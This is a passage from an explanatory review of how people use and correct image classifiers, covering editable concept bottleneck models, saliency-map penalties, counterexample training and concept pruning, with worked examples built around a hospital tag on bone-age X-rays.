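Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. A model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", along with a diagnosis, and was right on 70 per cent of the photographs. Participants could edit each concept with a slider. Seven did, making 93 edits, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Those who made edits were right 78.6 per cent of the time, and the others 78.0 per cent. Both figures are higher than the model's accuracy, but no participant worked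 without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

Doctors who saw saliency maps as well as the concepts were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for those who saw only the concepts. With so few people, this difference was not significant, though it suggests that a map might help someone check whether the model found a concept in the right place.

In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that read pictures of the cards. The concepts were facts about the game, such as the total of the player's cards, and the label was the best move. One of the study's two models recommended the right move 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had trained the other on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens, which reduced its accuracy to 81 per cent. Of the 52 players who could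 edit concepts, 23 did.

Players did better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the recommended move, but editing the concepts brought no further significant improvement. With the less accurate model and no saliency maps, players who edited chose the right move 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for players who could have edited but didn't. With the more accurate model, players who edited did worse, at 83.8 per cent compared with 86.6 per cent. Each group had about 13 players, who decided for themselves whether to edit, so these differences could reflect which players chose to edit rather than the effect of editing.

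Furby and colleagues then applied the simulated test to the edits people had actually made. In the skin study and with the less accurate blackjack model, the concept values generally stayed as accurate or became more accurate. Yet the models' labels mostly did not improve and sometimes became less accurate, again with the exception of the less accurate blackjack model.

Several causes probably contributed. The models gave little weight to many of the concepts people corrected, as with the crest in the sparrow example. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models rely on different concepts for the same decision. For example, a dermatologist corrects the features she finds diagnostic, but the model may have learned to use others. People also usually changed only two or three values per image, so they may have corrected one error and left another that it had been cancelling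 out.

Many edits were not meant as corrections. In the blackjack study, only 83 of the 243 edits moved a value once, to a clear yes or no. In the rest, players chose an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly, often to see how the model would react. Bogani and colleagues criticise the sliders for allowing intermediate values, because nobody knows what it means for an ace to be 60 per cent present. Players using the accurate model also had almost nothing to correct. It identified 99.8 per cent of the concepts correctly, so nearly any lasting change would have introduced an error.

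The concept values may not mean what their names suggest, either. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the usual design as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\,[\,W_F W_C\,\phi(x)\,]_k$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal description of the image, $W_C$ turns it into concept values, $W_F$ turns those into a score for each class, and the model predicts the class $k$ with the highest score. They point out that with enough concepts, $W_C$ can consist of random numbers and training can still find a $W_F$ that gives accurate labels. In such a model, the value called "striped chest" has nothing to do with stripes, and a person who corrects it changes the label in an arbitrary direction. Bogani and colleagues reduced this risk by using only six concepts and training the two parts separately, with the second part learning from correct annotations.

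Editing can also lead people to accept a label they would otherwise have questioned. When blackjack players edited concepts, their move matched one of the model's recommendations 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent when they did not edit. Dermatologists agreed with the model's first diagnosis less often when they edited, on 65.6 per cent of those photographs compared with 81.8 per cent of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists had enough expertise to treat the model as a second opinion, whereas an unsure player might follow whatever it recommended after the edit.

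### Accepting more or overruling more

None of these experiments compared all three kinds of explanation on the same images, and the share of wrong predictions ranged from about 1 per cent to two thirds, so their overall accuracies are not comparable. The table therefore separates right and wrong predictions and shows, in percentage points, how much each explanation changed people's decisions compared with seeing the prediction alone. It leaves out the altered photographs from 2021, and its figures for wrong predictions on sparrows rely on the rough estimates above.

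| Explanation | Images | Right decisions when the model was right | Right decisions when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM map | 1,000 classes | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Grad-CAM map | Dog breeds | +2.7 | −2.2 |
| Similar images | 1,000 classes | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| Similar images | Dog breeds | +4.4 | −8.7 |
| Matching patches, version 2 | Bird species | −3.9 | +12.2 |
| Concepts | Two sparrows | +5 | about −5 |
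| Editable concepts | Two sparrows | +4 | about +5 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, and the one for matching patches also reflects a change of classifier. Still, saliency maps, similar dogs and fixed concepts all moved people towards accepting the model's answer, whether or not it was right. People seem to treat an explanation as a reason to believe the prediction unless something in it visibly contradicts the prediction. A heatmap over the right part of the animal rarely does this, but mismatched patches do, as does a concept the person can see is wrong, particularly if correcting it changes the label.

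Saliency maps have the weakest evidence for helping people overrule single predictions. Examples help when they show a difference between the image and the predicted class, but they do harm when the classes look alike and every example comes from the predicted one. Editable concepts are the only display in the table that may have improved decisions on both right and wrong predictions among classes that look alike, but the improvement on wrong predictions was measured on only four photographs. Matching patches and editable concepts were both tested on birds from the same collection, but one test had 200 possible species and the other had two, so it is unclear which display would help more people catch the same mistake.

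## Correcting the model by marking its saliency maps

To change the classifier itself rather than overrule one prediction, the radiologist can paint over the bright patch on the saliency map to mark it as an area the model should ignore. The program stores her painting as a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the X-ray, with ones over the tag. A training procedure can then either penalise the model for being sensitive to the painted pixels, or change those pixels and train the model on the altered X-ray with the original label.

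### Penalising sensitivity to the painted region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the mask to the loss that training tries to minimise:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ to the correct class of each image $n$ ($y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise). In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if somebody painted pixel $d$ of image $n$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the model's log-probabilities, so the term grows when the painted region is bright on an input-gradient map. The last term, called weight decay, keeps the weights $\theta$ small.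 The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The penalty only shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients in relevant regions because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and a model that predicts with high confidence may legitimately have small ones.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let $h$ be +1 if the bones look pre-pubertal and −1 if they look like a toddler's, and let $t$ be 1 if the X-ray has a tag and 0 if it doesn't. The score is $s = w_h h + w_t t$, and the probability of pre-puberty is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty is $w_t(1-2p)$. The table compares three invented models on a tagged pre-puberty X-ray, where $h$ and $t$ are both 1, with $\lambda_1 = 0.002$ and no weight decay.

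| Weights ($w_h$, $w_t$) | Usual loss | Squared gradient on the tag | Total loss | Probability of pre-puberty for a tagged toddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0.018 | 8.36 | 0.035 | 88% |
| 3, 1 | 0.018 | 0.93 | 0.020 | 12% |
| 4, 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | 2% |

All three models give this X-ray a score of 4, so the usual loss is the same for each. The penalty nearly doubles the total loss for the model that relies on the tag, so training moves weight from the tag to the bones. This also corrects the prediction for the toddler's tagged X-ray, although nobody painted on it.

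Developers normally choose a constant such as $\lambda_1$ by testing several values on held-out images, but here those images usually contain the same shortcut, so a penalty of zero would score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the usual loss are about equal, as in the first row of the table. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger penalty the labels had too little influence on training and the model did no better than chance.

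Their main test on images used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade was random. A network trained without masks got 55 per cent of the test images right, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on ordinary digits. With the penalty, it got about 96 per cent right. Because the researchers had placed the squares themselves, they had an exact mask for every image without anyone having to paint one.

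### Changing what is in the painted region

CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's procedure, uses the same mask to make altered copies of the image for training. It can fill the marked region with random values, other chosen content, or whatever appears there in other training images of the same class.

In the two-input example, a copy of the pre-puberty X-ray without the tag has $h = 1$ and $t = 0$. The usual loss on this copy is 0.313 for the model that relies on the tag, 0.049 for the mixed model and 0.018 for the model that uses only the bones. Adding the copy to the training data therefore favours the model that uses only the bones, without an extra term in the loss. Teso and Kersting show that, for a linear classifier, such copies push the weights towards ignoring the difference between the original and the copy, which is also the aim of the penalty. Since the method changes only the data, it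 works with models that have no usable gradients.

They tested it on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square. Accuracy on the test images was 48 per cent without corrections, 82 per cent with one altered copy of every training image, and 85 per cent with three or five copies. The gradient penalty also reached 85 per cent. A program again supplied perfect corrections. The 17 students in the study only answered questions about how much they trusted a learning system.

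The choice of filling matters more for the hospital tag than it did for the grey squares. If every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, filling the region from another pre-puberty X-ray puts a tag back. Random noise removes the tag, but if only pre-puberty X-rays get noise in the corner, the model can learn that anything unusual in the corner means pre-puberty. Putting the same noise on X-rays of other ages should prevent this. The problem didn't arise in the clothing test because every class had squares.

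### A biologist's rule for diseased leaves

Schramowski and colleagues used the penalty on a shortcut that had entered real data by accident. Their 2,410 images showed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient gel called agar. One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. The hyperspectral network was 99 per cent accurate, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Its Grad-CAM maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

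A plant biologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that it was always wrong for the network to use the background. The researchers applied this judgement to every image with a mask that covered everything but the leaf. The feedback came from a person, but she did not mark thousands of maps herself, and the researchers describe the interaction as simulated. They penalised gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of at the pixels.

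They had no images without the shortcut to test on, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. The figures below are for the hyperspectral network and give healthy and infected leaves equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Test images | Without the penalty (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99 | 95 |
| Average colour of the background | 81 | 87 |
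| Average colour of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The corrected model scored four points lower on the original images, but between 6 and 32 points higher once the agar could no longer help. The colour network was harder to correct. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, and none made it ignore the background completely. They suggest that the hyperspectral network had a better alternative because it could use the light that the leaf reflects beyond the visible range. A model discouraged from using a shortcut still needs other information in the image to classify it.

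Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the bottom left corner of the photographs, a fault much like the one involving the hospital tag. Afterwards the saliency maps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy on the test photographs fell from 78 to 73 per cent. The fall could mean that the model had stopped using the tag or that it had become worse at recognising images in general. The team did not test it on photographs in which the tag was no longer associated with horses, so the only evidence that it had stopped using the tag comes from the maps, which the training had penalised for highlighting it.

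### Doubts about the penalty

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, cite Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of six correction methods as evidence that training with penalties on explanations often does no better than training on labels alone, and sometimes does worse. They say this happens because saliency maps can be a poor guide to what a model relies on, and because the label and explanation terms of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that the model hardly learns.

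Tao and Shokri's own experiments used small training sets and ready-made marks on the relevant part of each image. In one, networks learned to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from cats, which had round ones. The researchers then tested the networks on triangles and circles alone, to see whether they had learned to use head shape. After training on 100 drawings, networks that had only labels were right 62.3 per cent of the time, and networks with the gradient penalty 60.6 per cent. Tao and Shokri's method reached 81.3 per cent. It alternates ordinary training with a second stage, in which the network learns to process the whole image as if it had seen only the marked part. They tuned the learning rates of their own method more thoroughly than those of the others, which may explain some of the gap.

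*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern. The researchers wanted a network to classify gender from the person in a photograph instead of from stereotypical surroundings. They used 1,830 photographs, half labelled male and half female, and simulated the user's feedback with existing outlines of the people. They tried CAIPI with distorted backgrounds, the gradient penalty, and both together. The overlap score in the table, from 0 to 1, compares the network's saliency map with the outline of the person. Each row gives the version of a method with the highest overlap.

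| Method | Overlap with the person | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.316 | 74.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.356 | 72.4 |
| CAIPI, five copies per image | 0.502 | 66.1 |
| Both, one copy per image | 0.487 | 73.3 |

CAIPI improved the maps most but lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points. A version with only one copy of each selected image raised accuracy slightly, to 75.4 per cent, but on a test set of 257 photographs that gain is about two more correct classifications.

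Satriani and colleagues also report that the errors became more balanced between women and men. With no correction, 53.8 per cent of the misclassified people were women, compared with 52.0 per cent with five copies per image. But the network made more errors on both women and men. By these figures, the share of all test photographs in which it misclassified a woman rose from 13.7 to 17.6 per cent, and the share in which it misclassified a man from 11.7 to 16.3 per cent.

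The study had no shifted test set, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from stereotypes that the network had rightly stopped using. Its most useful result for someone planning to collect marks is that correcting images the network had classified correctly and confidently improved the maps more, in most comparisons, than correcting images on which it was unsure. With five copies per image, the overlap was 0.502 for the confidently classified images and 0.229 for those on which the network was unsure. Programs that ask for labels usually pick the second kind. The result makes sense if the network is confident because of a shortcut. It is also awkward, because people looking for faults tend to start from the errors.

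### Better maps with little change in behaviour

The 2026 study by Dembinsky and colleagues is the most serious objection to correcting a model through its saliency maps, because it measured maps and behaviour separately, on a shifted test set. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a type of background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They derived the masks from how they had built the images, so the masks outlined the clothing exactly.

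They used the same masks in four ways. Two constrain the saliency map. "Invariance" penalises the share of the map that falls outside the object, and "alignment" rewards the map for matching the object's outline. The other two add training images. "Sufficiency" adds a copy of each image showing only the object on a plain background, with the correct label. "Uncertainty" adds a copy with the object covered and trains the model to give every class the same probability for that copy.

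Constraining the saliency map increased the share that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the shifted test set by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. It also most reliably increased foreground preference, which measures whether a model does better with the object alone than with the shortcut alone. Covering the object rarely helped, and the benefits of the four methods did not add up when all were combined.

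These figures probably overstate how well every method works. For each one, the researchers report the result from the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test set. A hospital without such a set could not choose the weight this way.

How can a map improve so much when the model hardly changes? A gradient describes the model's response to very small changes in an image, and a model can be insensitive to small changes in the tag but very sensitive to its removal. Suppose $t$ is now the brightness of the tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for the usual white letters, and one unit inside the network contributes

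$$6 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(t-0.5)}}$$

to the pre-puberty score. This contribution is almost 0 without a tag and almost 6 with one, and nearly all of the increase happens around half brightness. At full brightness the slope is only 0.005. The penalty is therefore close to zero and the map is dark over the tag, yet erasing the tag would lower the score by almost 6. A copy of the X-ray without the tag exposes the fault immediately because the model has to classify it.

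With the methods in this study that constrain the map, training can also lower the penalty without making the model less sensitive to the tag, because the penalty depends only on how the map is distributed over the image. If the gradients on the tag add up to 6 and those on the hand to 4, 60 per cent of the map is on the tag. Training can reduce that to 30 per cent by raising the hand's total to 14 while the tag's stays at 6. The penalty halves, although the model is as sensitive to the tag as before. The original penalty of Ross and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, since it uses the size of the gradients themselves.

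Other results from Dembinsky and colleagues fit this account. They constrained input-gradient maps during training, and the improvement carried over to closely related methods such as SmoothGrad, but less well to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. In one case, where a coloured square matched the label 95 per cent of the time, the combined method improved accuracy, foreground preference and the maps, but the maps became less faithful to what the model was sensitive to. The researchers interpret this as training having moved the maps further towards the object than it moved the model's behaviour.

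After retraining her classifier, a radiologist can test whether it still relies on the tag by pasting tags onto other X-rays and counting how many change class. This is a better test than checking whether the tag is still bright in the saliency map, because a dim tag could reasonably convince her that she had succeeded even if the classifier still used it.

The small gains are hard to reconcile with the jump from 55 to 96 per cent on the grey-square digits. Part of the explanation may be that the digits were an easy case, with plain backgrounds and small networks. Ross and colleagues also masked the shortcut itself and used a penalty about as large as the usual loss. In the clothing study, the invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the usual loss, although Dembinsky and colleagues say that its effect on the maps levelled off even at small settings. Their averages also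 include models that relied on the shortcut only weakly and so had little to correct. The objection is stronger against treating a better map as proof of a correction than against penalties in general.

### Penalising sensitivity around the image as well

One remedy is to check the slope near the image as well as at the image itself. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, replace the penalty with the largest one they can find when the masked pixels vary within a set range:

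$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $\xi$ is a change of size less than $\epsilon$ to the image, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only masked pixels change. In the tag brightness example, a large enough $\epsilon$ would bring half brightness into range, where the slope is 30 instead of 0.005, and the penalty would detect the model's reliance on the tag.

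Finding the exact maximum is not practical for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, searching for the worst change, or calculating an upper limit that no change can exceed. The table compares the last of these, the certified version, with the original penalty. Its figures are for the group of images on which each model did worst, such as harmless skin lesions photographed with a coloured patch.

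| Images | Labels only (%) | Original penalty (%) | Certified penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 94.7 |
| Skin lesions with planted squares | 48.4 | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| Skin lesions with real patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Leaves on agar | 52.5 | 64.8 | 82.3 |

These gains are in the models' behaviour, measured by accuracy, and two of the four shortcuts were in the original data. On the lesions with real patches, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy but reduced average accuracy from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent, whereas the certified version raised both. On the leaves, the original penalty's worst-group accuracy also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points compared with 1.1 for the certified version.

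Ghitu and colleagues give certified results only for small networks. For a larger pre-trained network, they used the approximations and measured its sensitivity to relevant and irrelevant regions instead of its accuracy under a shift. Dembinsky and colleagues did not include this kind of penalty in their comparison, so it isn't clear whether the penalty would do better than training on the object alone.

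### The work of painting

The robust-penalty study used masks that already existed or came from a program, but the researchers also tested fewer and worse ones. They report that their method works with masks on only 20 per cent of the training images. On the digits, the certified version lost almost no performance until there were no masks at all, while the original penalty deteriorated quickly as masks became scarcer. To cover 20 per cent of 10,000 training X-rays, a hospital would still need to paint 2,000 masks, which would take nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each.

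In an additional test, Ghitu and colleagues left weight decay at its usual strength, and the older methods that used it did about equally well whatever share of the images had masks. Some of the improvement that researchers have credited to masks in these methods may therefore have come from weight decay. Similarly, random regions worked as well as human ones in visual question answering. The certified version used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its results.

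Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also penalised relevant parts of the image, while masks that were too small made little difference. A radiologist should therefore paint tightly around the tag and leave out any bone. She should also look for other shortcuts before she retrains, since Ghitu and colleagues warn that a model that loses one of several shortcuts may rely more on the rest.

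How often a network trains on marked images can matter as much as how many there are. In an experiment with tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, 5 per cent of the total, to make a network switch from one rule to the other. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

They also suggest a way to avoid painting. The program trains a model, masks the places its saliency maps highlight most, trains a second model that has to avoid those places, and repeats. An expert then picks the model with the most sensible maps. On the grey-square digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, although in some later repetitions the network went back to using the squares. The expert's choice still depends on the maps, so it is subject to all their problems.

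Money spent on painting could also buy ordinary labels. Tao and Shokri give prices of 1.2 cents for a label from an online worker and 3.6 cents for a box drawn around part of an image. A label and a box together cost as much as four labels, so adding boxes to every image saves money only if the model needs less than a quarter as many images. They report that their method needed between a third and a tenth as many. Radiologists charge more, and the ratio between their prices for the two tasks may be different.

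Few studies have had people mark the maps themselves. Sun and colleagues (2023) built one system for this, DeepFuse. Engineers use it to look for unreasonable saliency maps, redraw the relevant region and retrain the network from their drawings.

### Colour casts and blur

Some shortcuts don't occupy a separate region that a person could mark. When Dembinsky and colleagues gave each class of clothing its own colour cast, training on the object alone helped less, and less consistently, than it did with squares and backgrounds. The cast tints the shirt as well as the background, so a copy that shows only the shirt still has the tint that reveals the label. Constraining the map has the same problem, because a model that uses the tint in the shirt's pixels produces a map that falls entirely on the shirt, as the mask requires.

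Suppose one hospital's scanner makes all its X-rays slightly darker, and most of its patients are toddlers. If the radiologist paints over everything except the hand, the model can still detect the darker tone in the bones. If she paints over the hand too, the penalty discourages the model from using the bones at all. The outlines in the gender study had a similar gap because they included people's clothes, so a network that relied on stereotypes about clothing would have satisfied them completely.

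Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps barely highlighted a background blur even when the model relied on it, so a radiologist would see nothing to paint. If she learned of the blur another way, she could mask the whole background, as the biologist did with the agar. If the blur covered the entire X-ray, she would have the same problem as with a colour cast, because the blur would change the edges of the bones themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test blur, so this is an inference from how the masks work.

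Altered copies could still help with both faults if the alteration covered the whole image. The program could give each X-ray a random tone or amount of blur and keep its label, so that neither the tone nor the blur would predict the class any longer. This needs no mask, but someone has to be able to say that the tone or the blur is the problem.

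## Correcting the model through named concepts

A radiologist who knows that a classifier is relying on a tag or a tint can also name that concept instead of marking a region. In a concept bottleneck model, she can correct a concept's value on one X-ray, but this affects only the prediction for that X-ray. To make a classifier ignore a concept on every X-ray, researchers set the concept's weight to zero, penalise reliance on it during further training, or remove it from the network's activations.

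### Setting a concept's weight to zero

The weight edit needs a classifier whose last layer is a weighted sum of concept values. Most classifiers have no such layer, and training one in the way Koh and colleagues did requires concept annotations for the training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a finished network instead. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it and find its direction $v_j$ in the network's activations, as TCAV does. The concept's value for an image $x$ is how far the activations $f(x)$ extend in that direction:

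$$c_j(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

A new last layer then learns to predict the class from these values alone. To make a class ignore a concept, a person sets the concept's weight for that class to zero, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call pruning. They can then enlarge the remaining positive weights so that the total stays the same:

$$\tilde{w}_j = w_j\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}{\sum_{i \in R} w_i}\right)$$

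$P$ is the set of pruned concepts and $R$ the set of remaining ones.

Suppose the pre-puberty class has a weight of 2.0 for "hospital tag", 1.2 for "wrist bones formed" and 0.8 for "developed growth plates". Pruning the tag removes half of the total weight of 4.0, so rescaling doubles the other two weights to 2.4 and 1.6. The table applies this to two invented X-rays. The toddler's X-ray has a tag (a value of 1), with values of 0.1 for the wrist bones and 0.5 for the growth plates. The older child's X-ray, which belongs in the pre-puberty class, has no tag and a value of 0.8 for each clinical concept.

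| X-ray | Score of the strongest other class | Pre-puberty score before the edit | After pruning | After pruning and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler with tag | 1.50 (infancy) | 2.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Older child without tag | 2.00 (puberty) | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

Pruning corrects the toddler's classification but not the older child's, because the older child's image has no tag, so the tag added nothing to its score. During training, pre-puberty hands got 2.0 points from the tag. Without those points, the pre-puberty class scores below the puberty class, and rescaling makes up for the missing points.

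Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both edits in ten scenarios where they knew the shortcut. In one, every table in the training photographs appeared with a dog, but no table in the test photographs did. Average accuracy on the affected class rose from 65.6 to 68.6 per cent with pruning alone, and to 75.0 per cent with pruning and rescaling together. Pruning alone may have done so little because the test photographs, like the older child's X-ray, lacked the shortcut. Accuracy reached 85.9 per cent with further training on images from the test setting. The gains from editing varied widely, from none for beds to 22 points for cars in one scenario.

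Some of the network's accuracy depends on information that no listed concept covers. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the original network was right 88.8 per cent of the time and the converted one 77.7 per cent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the difference by adding a second predictor that uses the activations directly. But this predictor may still contain the shortcut after someone prunes the concept. In the ten scenarios, the gain from pruning and rescaling was 9.3 points without the second predictor and 5.8 with it.

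### Thirty people choose what to prune

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran an experiment in which people had to choose which concept to prune, because nobody would tell a radiologist which one to prune in a hospital. The volunteers were 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers, who each edited models in nine scenarios. Every model sorted photographs into five classes, one of which it could recognize by a shortcut. In one training set, for example, all the keyboards appeared with a cat, but the test keyboards did not.

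Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and selected the ones to remove. They did not know what the shortcut was, and they learned how their removals affected accuracy only after finishing all nine scenarios. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds.

The table compares their choices with three alternatives. Random pruning removed as many concepts as the participants did, from the same ten. Automatic pruning repeatedly removed whichever concept raised test accuracy most. Fine-tuning trained the model further on images from the test setting. The last two methods used information that the participants didn't have. The figures are accuracy on the affected class.

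| Edit | Concepts only (%) | Concepts and residual predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Random pruning | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Pruning by people | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Automatic pruning | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4 | 85.6 |

People's pruning improved accuracy about half as much as fine-tuning and roughly 80 per cent as much as automatic pruning. All 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the nine scenarios, and 26 improved it in at least six of them. The most important comparison is with random pruning, because it shows that the gain came from people's choices of which concepts to remove rather than from removing concepts as such. Saliency-map feedback failed the equivalent test in visual question answering.

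The experiment also measures the updated model's accuracy on a shifted test set, which most user studies leave out. However, the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class, and the display listed ten concepts by name, so participants only had to recognise an irrelevant one. The gains were also uneven, with accuracy rising from 52 to 79 per cent for keyboards but only from 58 to 61 per cent for paintings, which had appeared with lamps.

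In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) then tried to repeat the work. They confirmed that the conversion largely preserves a network's accuracy and does not need labelled concept data, but they could not reproduce the benefit of editing. In the scenarios with known shortcuts, accuracy was 86.4 per cent before and after pruning, with or without rescaling. In their user study, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 73.3 per cent when people did the pruning, compared with 74.1 per cent for random pruning and 74.7 per cent for automatic pruning.

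The two teams seem not to have been testing the same thing, since the original models began at 62 per cent accuracy and the reproduced ones at 82. The reproduced models may have relied less on the shortcuts, or the later figures may cover all five classes, on which the original models also started out much more accurate. Even automatic pruning made the reproduced models worse, so they apparently had no fault that participants could have repaired by removing a few of the listed concepts. Midavaine and colleagues also found details and code missing from the original work. The best evidence for human-guided pruning therefore rests on one experiment that another team failed to repeat, although that failure doesn't show that people choose concepts badly.

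### Penalising a concept during training

When concepts feed into a complicated network instead of a weighted sum, no single weight belongs to each concept. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, handle this case by applying the mask penalty of Ross and colleagues to concepts instead of pixels. In its simplest form, the extra term in the loss is

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \big(A_{ij}\, e_{ij}\big)^2$$

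Here $e_{ij}$ is the importance of concept $j$ for the prediction on image $i$, calculated with Integrated Gradients. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the person has said the model should ignore that concept and 0 otherwise. A rule such as "never use the colour grey" sets $A_{ij}$ for every image at once, whereas a person who paints masks has to find the tag on each X-ray.

Stammer and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated scenes with several objects. In the smaller of their two datasets, scenes in the first of three classes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test set. The second class has a similar shortcut in the material of a small sphere, and the third has none. A mask cannot separate the cube's colour from its shape because they occupy the same pixels.

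Their model first lists the shape, size, colour and material of each object in a scene, and a second network classifies the scene from that list. They compared it with an ordinary image network whose saliency maps they corrected using exact outlines of the relevant objects. The table gives accuracy on test scenes without the shortcuts. When the shortcuts were present, every version was right at least 96 per cent of the time.

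| Model and feedback | Three classes (%) | Seven classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, no feedback | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Image network, outlines of relevant objects | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Concept model, no feedback | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Concept model, correct rule for each class | 91.3 | 95.0 |

In the three-class task, feedback on concepts added almost ten points, while feedback on regions added half a point. But a program supplied the feedback, and it gave the complete rule for each class, such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". If people could state such rules for bone age, they would have little need to train a classifier. The researchers had also used fully annotated scenes of the same kind to train the part of the model that lists the objects.

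A more realistic test used only the rule "not grey" for all classes. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. Since the classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall change as a minor advantage and do not discuss this loss. The model may have relied more on the sphere's material once it could no longer use grey, which would fit Ghitu and colleagues' warning about removing only one of several shortcuts.

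### Removing a direction from the activations

The third operation works on an ordinary network, with no concept layer. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, named their work after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. They find the shortcut's direction $v$ in the activations as TCAV does and scale it to length 1. They then insert an extra step into the network that replaces the activations $a$ of every image with

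$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The first term deletes whatever the activations contain along $v$, and the second puts back the amount typical of a clean image. For the bone-age classifier, all X-rays would then look equally untagged to the later layers. The step requires no retraining, as *Reveal to Revise* (2023) points out in describing the method.

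Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that every other concept lies at right angles to $v$. The classifier from the last section, which gives bones a weight of 1 and the tag a weight of 3, shows what happens when this is false. Removing the direction $v$ changes the weights from $w$ to $w - (w \cdot v)v$. If $v$ points exactly at the tag, the new weights are 1 and 0, as intended. If $v$ leans 16 degrees towards the bones, so that $v = (0.28, 0.96)$, the new weights are 0.12 and −0.03. This removes nearly all of the tag's influence on the classifier, but also most of the bones' influence.

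Such a lean is likely in practice. If all the tagged X-rays show pre-puberty hands and the untagged ones show all ages, a classifier that separates the two groups will partly separate them by age. The radiologist could avoid this by pasting a tag onto 50 untagged X-rays from patients of different ages, so that each pair differs only in the tag. Koh and colleagues object more generally that finding a direction that predicts a concept well does not show how to change that concept alone.

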